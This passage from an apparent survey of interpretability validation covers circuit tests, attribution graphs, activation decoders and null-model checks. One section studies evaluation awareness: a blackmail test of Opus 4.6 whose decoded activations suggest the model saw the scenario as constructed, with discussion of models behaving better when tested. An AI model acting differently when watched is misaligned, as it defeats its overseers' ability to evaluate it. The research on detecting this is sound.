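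A reader of the post worried that the method sets the bar too high for a legitimate circuit, but it can also be too lenient. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it may pass an importantly false explanation, for instance one too vague to permit the swap that would expose the error. And if no other input in the data shares the property a part is said to detect, the method has nothing to swap in.

### Interchange interventions

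Scrubbing mostly checks that the output stays the same. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers make a swap that should change the output, and they predict the new output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The explanation being tested is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum at a certain location, and then adds z.

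To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activation at that location. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3) and inserts the saved activation. If the explanation is right, the network should now compute 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other explanations predict other answers:

| What the location supplies | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 12 |
| x only | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 |
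| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

The swaps test a claim about what the location contains and how later parts of the network use it. If the network and the explanation agreed for every pair of inputs, that would prove they match. Language models have far too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the two agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls this share interchange intervention accuracy. If they agree on 930 of 1,000 swaps, it is 0.93. This number also needs a baseline, because a location that does nothing will agree with the explanation whenever a swap is not supposed to change the answer. If half of the swaps are of this kind, such a location scores at least 0.5.

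Wang and colleagues used similar swaps to decide between two accounts of how GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name. The early heads might pass on the name itself, "John", or the position where it first occurred. They patched these heads with activations from sentences in which only the position signal differed. This reduced the gap by at least 88% of the reduction they got from patching the next group of heads in the chain. When only the name differed, the figure was less than 8%. So the early heads mainly pass on a position, which ablating them could not have shown.

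Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time on a difficult test, and its activations partly matched a step-by-step logical procedure. The other was right 46% of the time, and its activations showed no such match.

Before making swaps, researchers have to guess which location corresponds to which step. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls the number of possible pairings astronomically large. Newer methods search automatically and can match a step to a direction across many neurons. A search over enough directions may find one that fits by luck, so researchers have to test the match on inputs that the search did not use.

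### How six known circuits fared

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The tolerance was 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should no longer be related to the full model's performance on the same inputs.
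- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, assumed they were useless, and measured the effect of removing connections from them. A real connection counts as unnecessary if removing it does not clearly matter more than removing most of these.

They applied the tests to two circuits built into a model by compiling a program and to four that researchers had discovered in trained models. One of the four completes the year in which a period ends, as in "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and another predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

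| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit can fail equivalence even if it copies the model almost perfectly, for example if its gap is 0.01 below the model's on every sentence. A circuit can also pass equivalence or independence despite a real fault, because it passes whenever the test detects no clear difference or relationship, and tests on small samples often miss them. Suppose a test uses ten sentences, and the circuit fails equivalence only if it or the model wins on at least nine. A circuit with a true win rate of 70% would still pass about 85% of the time. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their tests miss such faults.

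The indirect object circuit did better on their more flexible tests. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's connections. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But about 20% of its connections could be removed with little loss of faithfulness, as could about half of those in the circuit for later years. Wang and colleagues had therefore found parts that matter a great deal for the task, but their circuit included unnecessary connections and left out part of the mechanism.

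### Attribution graphs

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, and attention heads are large components that may do many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that draws an *attribution graph*, a circuit made of much smaller features, for one prompt at a time.

Researchers first train a large set of sparse features to imitate the model's neuron layers. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded the easiest cases by including only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

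For the prompt under study, the researchers then add a correction wherever the replacement is wrong and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model. Like McCann's bars that could not fail, this match is guaranteed, so it provides no evidence about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may still work differently.

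The strength of each arrow in the graph is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. If the activation is 4 and the weight is 0.5, the strength is 2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the weaker ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

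To test a circuit, researchers disturb a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph implies. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one route that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 should therefore disrupt the last digit but not the rough size. With those features suppressed, the model answered 98 instead of 95, and the features for the rough size stayed mostly intact.

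The graph's prediction about the two routes held up, but an explanation of the digit 8, proposed after the result, failed on the next case. The explanation was that the model had added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against reading too much into such numbers.

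They describe their checks as generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations, but set no threshold for passing. They also had some freedom in how they ran the checks. In the detailed acronym example, they chose for each group the range of layers where suppressing it reduced the output most. They also kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the checks could not detect effects that come from changing where the model attends. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

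In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that the published examples were successes. A reader who sees only those examples will overestimate how often the method works on new prompts. Readers can try their own prompts, at least on open models, with the software released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

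### How an intervention can mislead

All these tests assume that a model with altered activations still works in roughly its usual way. A replacement activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and the response of later parts may then be no guide to how the model handles ordinary sentences. Lan and colleagues warn that a badly chosen corrupted prompt can produce large patching effects for this reason. In the indirect object task, Shi and colleagues found that when they used replacement activations from altered sentences, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros, which have problems of their own. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

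The choice of measure can also change which parts look important. Suppose head A raises the gap from 0 to 2 on one sentence, head B raises it from 3 to 6 on another, and neither affects the other's sentence. B matters more when measured by the gap, but A matters far more when measured by the probability of the right name compared with the wrong one, which A raises from 50% to 88% and B only from 95% to 99.8%.

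Another difficulty is compensation. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads, the gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup heads. Before the knockout, four had behaved much like Name Mover Heads, while others had copied both names equally or favoured the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because random parts of it were repeatedly switched off during training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats compensation as a sign of a wider problem, which is that networks often contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

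When researchers knock out an important part of a model, other parts may compensate and make it look unimportant. Researchers can check for this with path patching, which measures what a head sends directly to the output without letting other heads respond. They can also knock out the suspected backups along with the main heads. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies between inputs, so the check has to cover more than a few sentences.

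Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching can also make an unimportant direction look important. Suppose a model stores two numbers at some location, and later layers use only the second. The location holds (1, 0) when Mary is named first and (−1, 0) when John is. Because the second number is always 0, the later layers get no information from this location about the order of the names.

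Now a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers change together. Replacing the diagonal part of (1, 0) with that of (−1, 0) gives (0, −1). The second number, which never varied before, is now −1, and the later layers respond to it. The output changes as if John had come first in the sentence. The patch has activated a pathway that is inactive on every ordinary sentence, but the researcher concludes that the model uses this direction to track the order of the names.

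Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in the indirect object task and in factual recall. They did not reject the method, and showed a case where it succeeded when they used the known circuit to choose where to look. In 2024 Wu, Geiger and others, several of whom had developed the criticized methods, replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that everyone would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

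The reply gives less reason to suspect every such direction, but the problem in the two-number example can still occur. Two simple checks would reveal it there. The researcher could check whether the patched value (0, −1) ever occurs on a real sentence, and would find that it doesn't. The researcher could also patch only the number that later layers read, in which case 0 replaces 0 and the effect vanishes.

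### What a pass establishes

When a circuit passes well-controlled intervention tests, researchers have good evidence that its parts cause the behaviour on the inputs they tested. For the indirect object circuit, those inputs were sentences built from 15 templates. Other circuits may pass the same tests equally well.

Passing a test of the whole circuit also does not confirm the role assigned to each part. Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the Name Mover Heads copy names, but did not have time for some of the checks on the heads that detect the repetition. They had seen those heads attend to earlier copies of a token in random text, but had not confirmed from the weights that the heads detect a repeated name this way or copy its position. They also could not fully explain why the heads in the middle of the circuit attend where they do.

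Passing an intervention test in one model does not show that a circuit explanation holds in another. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, and again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer. However, some of those heads did not attend to either name.

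## Testing text decoded from activations

Decoded text is much easier to obtain than a circuit, because a language model writes it. Each passage also gets a score for how closely a second model can rebuild the original activation from the text alone. A high score means that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but the text may still be false.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

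Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built natural language autoencoders for three Anthropic models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model it explains. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns text into an activation. Training has four steps:

1. Run the model on many snippets of text and store an activation from the end of each.
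2. Ask another Claude model to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Train the verbalizer to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to turn the guesses back into activations.
3. Let the verbalizer describe new activations in its own words, and let the reconstructor rebuild each activation from the description.
4. Adjust both copies to make the rebuilding error smaller, with a penalty if the verbalizer's style drifts too far from that of the guesses. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

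The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

If the error is 0.12 and the distance is 0.40, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the average activation would score 0. The Claude autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

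This score does not require the text to make sense. In some early runs without the second step, the verbalizer ended up writing garbled text even though the FVE rose.

### Why a good score does not make a sentence true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying an activation and saying what it does. In their example, the first part of a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part explains that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation.

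The two copies might also develop a private code, in which a false word reliably stands for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of hidden messages in the wording. But a paraphrase keeps the names and facts in a description, which could still carry a code.

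In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial models, where the true content of every activation was known. The original reconstructor relied on false statements that had little effect on a separately trained one. For the coded items, 53% to 89% of these statements affected the rebuilt activation with the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% with the separately trained one. True statements kept their effect, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse.

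Dingeto also tested a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time. Suppose a description that mentions Paris scores 0.84. If it still scores 0.83 after "Paris" becomes "Rome", the reconstructor hardly uses the city. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims mattered by this test, though the true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when the content words were hidden, which suggests that it depends much more on the general subject than on particular facts.

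### How much of the text is invented

Anthropic introduced the method to the public as one that "does speak for itself", but the research paper recommends reading the decoded text for recurring themes, because individual claims are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) found that, for Opus 4.6, the input supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about people and other entities, and 24% of claims about details. Many false claims were close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

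Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging single sentences.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model compared each claim in a description with the input. In a separate test, the same model read only the description and tried to pick the input's true continuation from ten options.

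| Model explained | Claims the input contradicts or does not support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions are therefore useful but unreliable. The middle column is not quite an error rate, because a correct statement about a plan the model has not yet written down could also count as unsupported.

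It is unclear whether more training makes the decoded text less reliable. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the score improved. Zhang and Turner saw the share of true claims fall from 21% to 7.6% on Qwen2.5-7B.

They also trained an autoencoder whose starting guesses were deliberately false. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. In another run, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, and training soon removed the sentence. Training seems to discard words that are the same for every activation, but it can keep false claims that vary with the activation in a way the reconstructor can use.

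Two groups have tried to fix this. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarded text that helped it remove the noise. On Gemma-3-12B, unsupported claims fell from 77.8% to 60.8%. Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen facts readable, so that a simple classifier can check the text against the activation. In a small language model, the classifier ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. This method helps only developers willing to change the model they want to explain.

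### Case studies and their corroboration

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The researchers note that a language model would probably do well on these tests just by reading the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found the same problem with earlier decoders, whose descriptions on some tasks added nothing to what could be learned from the input.

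The case studies are more informative because each compares the decoded text with evidence from another source. The language-switching and ignored-tool cases come from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release.

| Behaviour of Opus 4.6 | What the decoded text suggested | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | It takes the user for a native Russian speaker | Search of the training data | Translated English prompts with replies left in the original language |
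| Reports 491 when a rigged tool returns 492 | It had already worked out 491 itself | Attribution graph | Its own answer had more influence than the tool's |
| Rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit" | It plans the rhyme at the line break | Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and steer with the difference | Rhymes with "mouse" or "house" about half the time |
| Gives an even number when asked for an odd one | It represents even numbers as rewarded | Change "rewarded" to "penalised" and steer | More odd numbers than after a random change |

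For the last two checks, the researchers ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The rhyme result alone could mean that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. The other edit contains no new number, yet the model changed its answer, so the state seems to affect the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that this does not show that the state is a belief, because the model may just respond to the edit as it would to a new instruction. The experiment is also fragile, and did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

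Of the checks, the search of the training data depends least on the autoencoder. It found examples that could plausibly have caused the behaviour, but only retraining without them could show that they did.

Some of the hypotheses could often be guessed without the decoded text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described four of the paper's cases, including the first three in the table, to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, the cause the decoded text suggested was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. By Popper's standard, these hypotheses were not very risky, and most of the support for them comes from the later checks.

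### Decoders that answer questions

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model hiding something?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples each. Researchers can ask an oracle about the specific topics that interest them, but the question also suggests an answer. A verbalizer's unprompted mention of Russian is therefore better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian.

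*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found many of the oracles' answers too vague to refute. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a set of 77 answers, 49% of which a language model judged to be vague or generic. Oracles can also succeed without extracting any information about the model's reasoning. They may answer from the words they recover near the activation, or from prior knowledge of the subject.

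To test for the first shortcut, the researchers collected 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the model had written both for solvable problems and for problems with missing information. The oracle classified both instances of the phrase the same way in 53 of the 54 pairs and never identified the missing information. To test for the second shortcut, they ran the oracle with no activation. On some politically censored topics, it revealed more that way than with real activations.

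Oracles did better at tasks closer to their training. One detected that researchers had pushed a model's activations towards the concept of pirates when the change was not yet visible in the model's writing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses better training data and activations from several layers to try to reduce the problems.

Word order in a question can affect the answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed. If "evaluation" leads by 2 points in one order and trails by 1 in the other, its average lead is 0.5, and word order has more influence than the activation.

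### "The model believes it is being tested"

Developers want to know whether a model recognises a safety test, because it might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. One Anthropic test gives Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer. In one run, the model declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but the text decoded from its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

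These observations would help decide whether the model believed it was being tested:

| Observation | Supports the claim | Counts against it | Possible without the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the activation and its neighbours several times | Testing comes up repeatedly | It comes up once | No |
| Rewrite the test as a realistic request | Mentions become rarer | They stay as common | No |
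| Use an exam-style question from someone who clearly needs the answer | Mentions disappear | They continue | No |
| Use a real conversation about designing tests | The text doesn't describe the model as being tested | It does | No |
| Suppress the state inside the model | The model acts as it does in ordinary use | Nothing changes | No |
| Compare behaviour on the original and realistic versions | It differs | It is the same | Yes |
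| Ask the model afterwards | It reports a suspicion | It reports none | Yes |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Mentions of testing fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were within the noise. When they steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, mentions rose and fell as expected. They also compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use, decoding 50 tokens per transcript and flagging any transcript where at least one description referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never wrote that it was being tested.

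Even a small error rate can make this rule flag many transcripts. If the verbalizer wrongly mentions a test at 0.1% of tokens, and the errors are independent, the rule will flag about 5% of transcripts. At 1% of tokens, it will flag about 40%. In ordinary coding sessions, the rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. The method can also miss suspicions. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the decoded text mentioned it, so a lack of mentions is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

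Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but say it might only represent artificial prompts or a benchmark's format. The exam-style question in the table checks for this because it has the format of a test without being one. The conversation about designing tests checks whether the state represents testing as a topic. Both of the flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, which is consistent with the state representing that topic, but two cases are too few to confirm this. The exam-style check also assumes that the model treats the person's story as true. If the decoded text still mentions testing, the model may have treated the question as a disguised test.

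Outsiders can make only the last two observations on Opus 4.6, and both are weak evidence because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour and may not answer honestly when asked. Anyone with enough computing power can make all seven observations on the open models with released autoencoders.

### Decoded sentences and feature labels

Researchers can keep testing a feature label on new passages because it applies to all of them, whereas a decoded sentence concerns only one activation at one token. The verbalizer may also produce a different sentence if it is run again. A decoded sentence gives no number to compare with a measurement, and it usually doesn't state a causal link. Karvonen and colleagues examined prompt changes that altered a model's behaviour and found that the decoded text stated the causal link for only 0.6% of them.

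Researchers can make decoded text easier to test by turning it into a general rule. After the Russian case, they might predict that if at least 5 of 10 descriptions before the reply call the user a Russian speaker, the model will answer in Russian at least 80% of the time. Results on new prompts could refute this prediction. For single descriptions, Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting what identifies the activation separately from what it supposedly does, and marking the supposed effect as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

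## Checking against systems whose answer is known

A researcher who explains part of an ordinary language model usually has no known correct explanation to compare against. Even if the explanation passes its tests, the method may be one that produces convincing explanations of anything. Researchers can check for such false alarms by running the whole method on a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism in question, and seeing whether they still get an explanation. They can check for misses by planting a mechanism in a model or in artificial data and seeing whether the method finds it.

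### The dead salmon

The best-known null model is the dead salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put the salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small cubes, called voxels, and compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal at rest. The difference was statistically significant in 16 voxels, several of them clustered in the salmon's brain cavity.

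The error came from running so many tests. Bennett and colleagues used a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real signal passes about once in 1,000 times, so about 8 of the 8,064 voxels should pass by luck. A multiple-comparison correction makes the threshold stricter to allow for this. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. They used two more flexible corrections, and no voxel passed either.

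All the major software packages already offered such corrections. But in a later full paper with the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted 67 of 260 studies in the 2008 volume of the journal *NeuroImage* that had not used one.

The same arithmetic applies to interpretability. Someone who tests 131,000 features for a link with doctors, at a threshold of 0.001, should expect about 131 links by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons addresses only that error. Bennett and colleagues point out that researchers also exaggerate an effect when they select the voxels with the strongest correlations and report those correlations from the same data. Selecting the best-scoring feature labels and reporting those same scores is the same mistake, which researchers can avoid by scoring the selected labels again on new passages.

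### Saliency maps after randomisation

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Leavitt and Morcos later reviewed, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to saliency maps. They randomised the weights of image models layer by layer, starting at the output. They also trained models on shuffled labels, and these models memorised over 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones. A map that shows what a model has learned should change in both cases.

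Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized.

Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value were the most misleading. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 5, where the zeros are background and the fives are the object. Gradients of 2, −1, 3 and 1 give the map 0, 0, 15, 5, and random gradients of −3, 2, 1 and −4 give 0, 0, 5, −20. Both maps leave the background blank and highlight the object, because a pixel with value 0 gives 0 whatever its gradient, but the last pixel changes sign. When Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps before and after randomisation, the maps still looked alike, although their correlation fell to about zero when signs were counted.

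### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon demonstration on a BERT language model with random weights. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, which could tell positive from negative reviews better than chance.

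A multiple-comparison correction removes the correlations, which arise by chance from making many comparisons, as in the dead salmon study. It doesn't remove the probe's success, which may not be due to chance. Even a network with random weights turns "terrible" and "wonderful" into different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment, because it was never trained.

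To test whether learning matters, researchers have to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. They run the same method on B randomised networks and count the number k that score at least as high as the trained one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B).

If 4 of 99 randomised networks score at least as high as the trained network, p = (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05. The 1 added to each count is the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would finish in the top five 5% of the time. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(1 + B), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

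*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three kinds of probe, each with 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, significantly beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and the 1,000 sentences in this experiment may have been too few to confirm it.

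The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to each token, and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the random layers still accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

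With entirely random networks as the comparison, the researchers could not have separated the contribution of the layers from that of the embeddings. Each kind of null model answers a different question:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on anything the model learned? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
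| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Is the result tied to particular neurons or directions? |
| Partly trained model | Was the result already there earlier in training? |
| Shuffled labels for the probe | Could the probe fit labels unrelated to the text? |

Several of these are cheap even for large models, because they require no retraining of the model.

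Methods that intervene on a model still need null models for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which circuit searches and methods for matching a network to an algorithm also produced explanations of random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Automatic scores for feature labels often fail to separate trained models from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares several null models, based on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to investigate what the labels describe. In one, the trained weights are intact but each token gets a new random vector every time it appears. Labels for that model's features scored close to chance. This shows that labels can fail the scoring test, so the networks with random weights must contain something for the labels to describe.

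Much of it seems to be individual words. A random network still responds consistently to "doctor", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that token, and the label "the word doctor" is then correct. The researchers measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active only on "doctor" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally between "doctor", "nurse", "surgeon" and "clinic" has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random ones it tended to stay low. It can't replace label scores, because it was also high when the tokens were noise. A feature spread over many tokens is a better sign of learning if a label also predicts where it is active.

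The scores are not always so similar. In the smallest Pythia models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Earlier studies also found clear differences, one in a single-layer language model and another in models trained on chess games.

### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds each feature's direction. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

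On activations from Gemma 2 2B, the baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing means detecting a concept from a single feature, and guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, researchers change features for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still says people there speak French.

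No single baseline did this well at everything. For one common type of autoencoder, the results were:

| Version | Variation in activations explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result is more damaging. A completely random set of directions beat guessing by 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary. With 73,728 features, some will line up with any concept by chance, as some of the salmon's voxels did with the photographs.

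The editing result is weaker than it looks, because the soft-frozen decoder could still have learned a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues describe the permitted changes as vanishingly small, but the limit only requires each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A direction made of 0.8 parts its starting point and 0.6 parts a true feature at right angles to it meets that limit exactly, and its similarity to the true feature is 0.6. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The editing score fell to 0.68 when the limit was tightened to 0.95, and it was 0.55 with a fully random decoder.

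Across several models and types of autoencoder, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of how much variation they explained, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. But the baselines show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence of learned features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not sparse autoencoders as such.

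### Why a tie does not refute the trained features

Trained features may still be meaningful when random features score just as well, because the test could be too easy to tell them apart.

Suppose half of the features in a dictionary are real, in the sense that the model learned and uses them. If 80% of real features and 80% of meaningless ones pass a label test, a feature that passes still has a 50% chance of being real, so the result should not change a researcher's confidence in it. If instead 90% of real features and only 30% of meaningless ones passed, a pass would raise the chance to 75%.

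A tie refutes the argument that a feature must be real because it scored well, so someone with no other evidence has no reason left to believe in the feature. But a researcher who also changed the feature and correctly predicted the effect on the model's output still has that evidence, provided random features would not have passed the same test.

A label may also be true in both a trained network and a random one. "Active on the word doctor" can accurately describe a feature in a random network, but the further claim that the network learned a concept of doctors is false.

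### Testing the benchmarks

Developers use SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, to compare types of sparse autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench measures. He repeated each on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked them during autoencoder training, and applied those he could to artificial data with known features.

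Two measures, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for instance from examples in which all doctors are male. Researchers remove the features most linked to the false cue and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether only the classifier for that category loses accuracy. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

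On the artificial data, Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder by giving it the true features and their exact activations. The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary trained autoencoders, even at the usual setting of 10 removed features. Nobody could have discovered this with a real language model, because no perfect autoencoder is available for one.

The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Repeating it on one autoencoder changed the score by only about 0.2%, but it did not separate similar autoencoders well. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance. Four of those 7 measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations.

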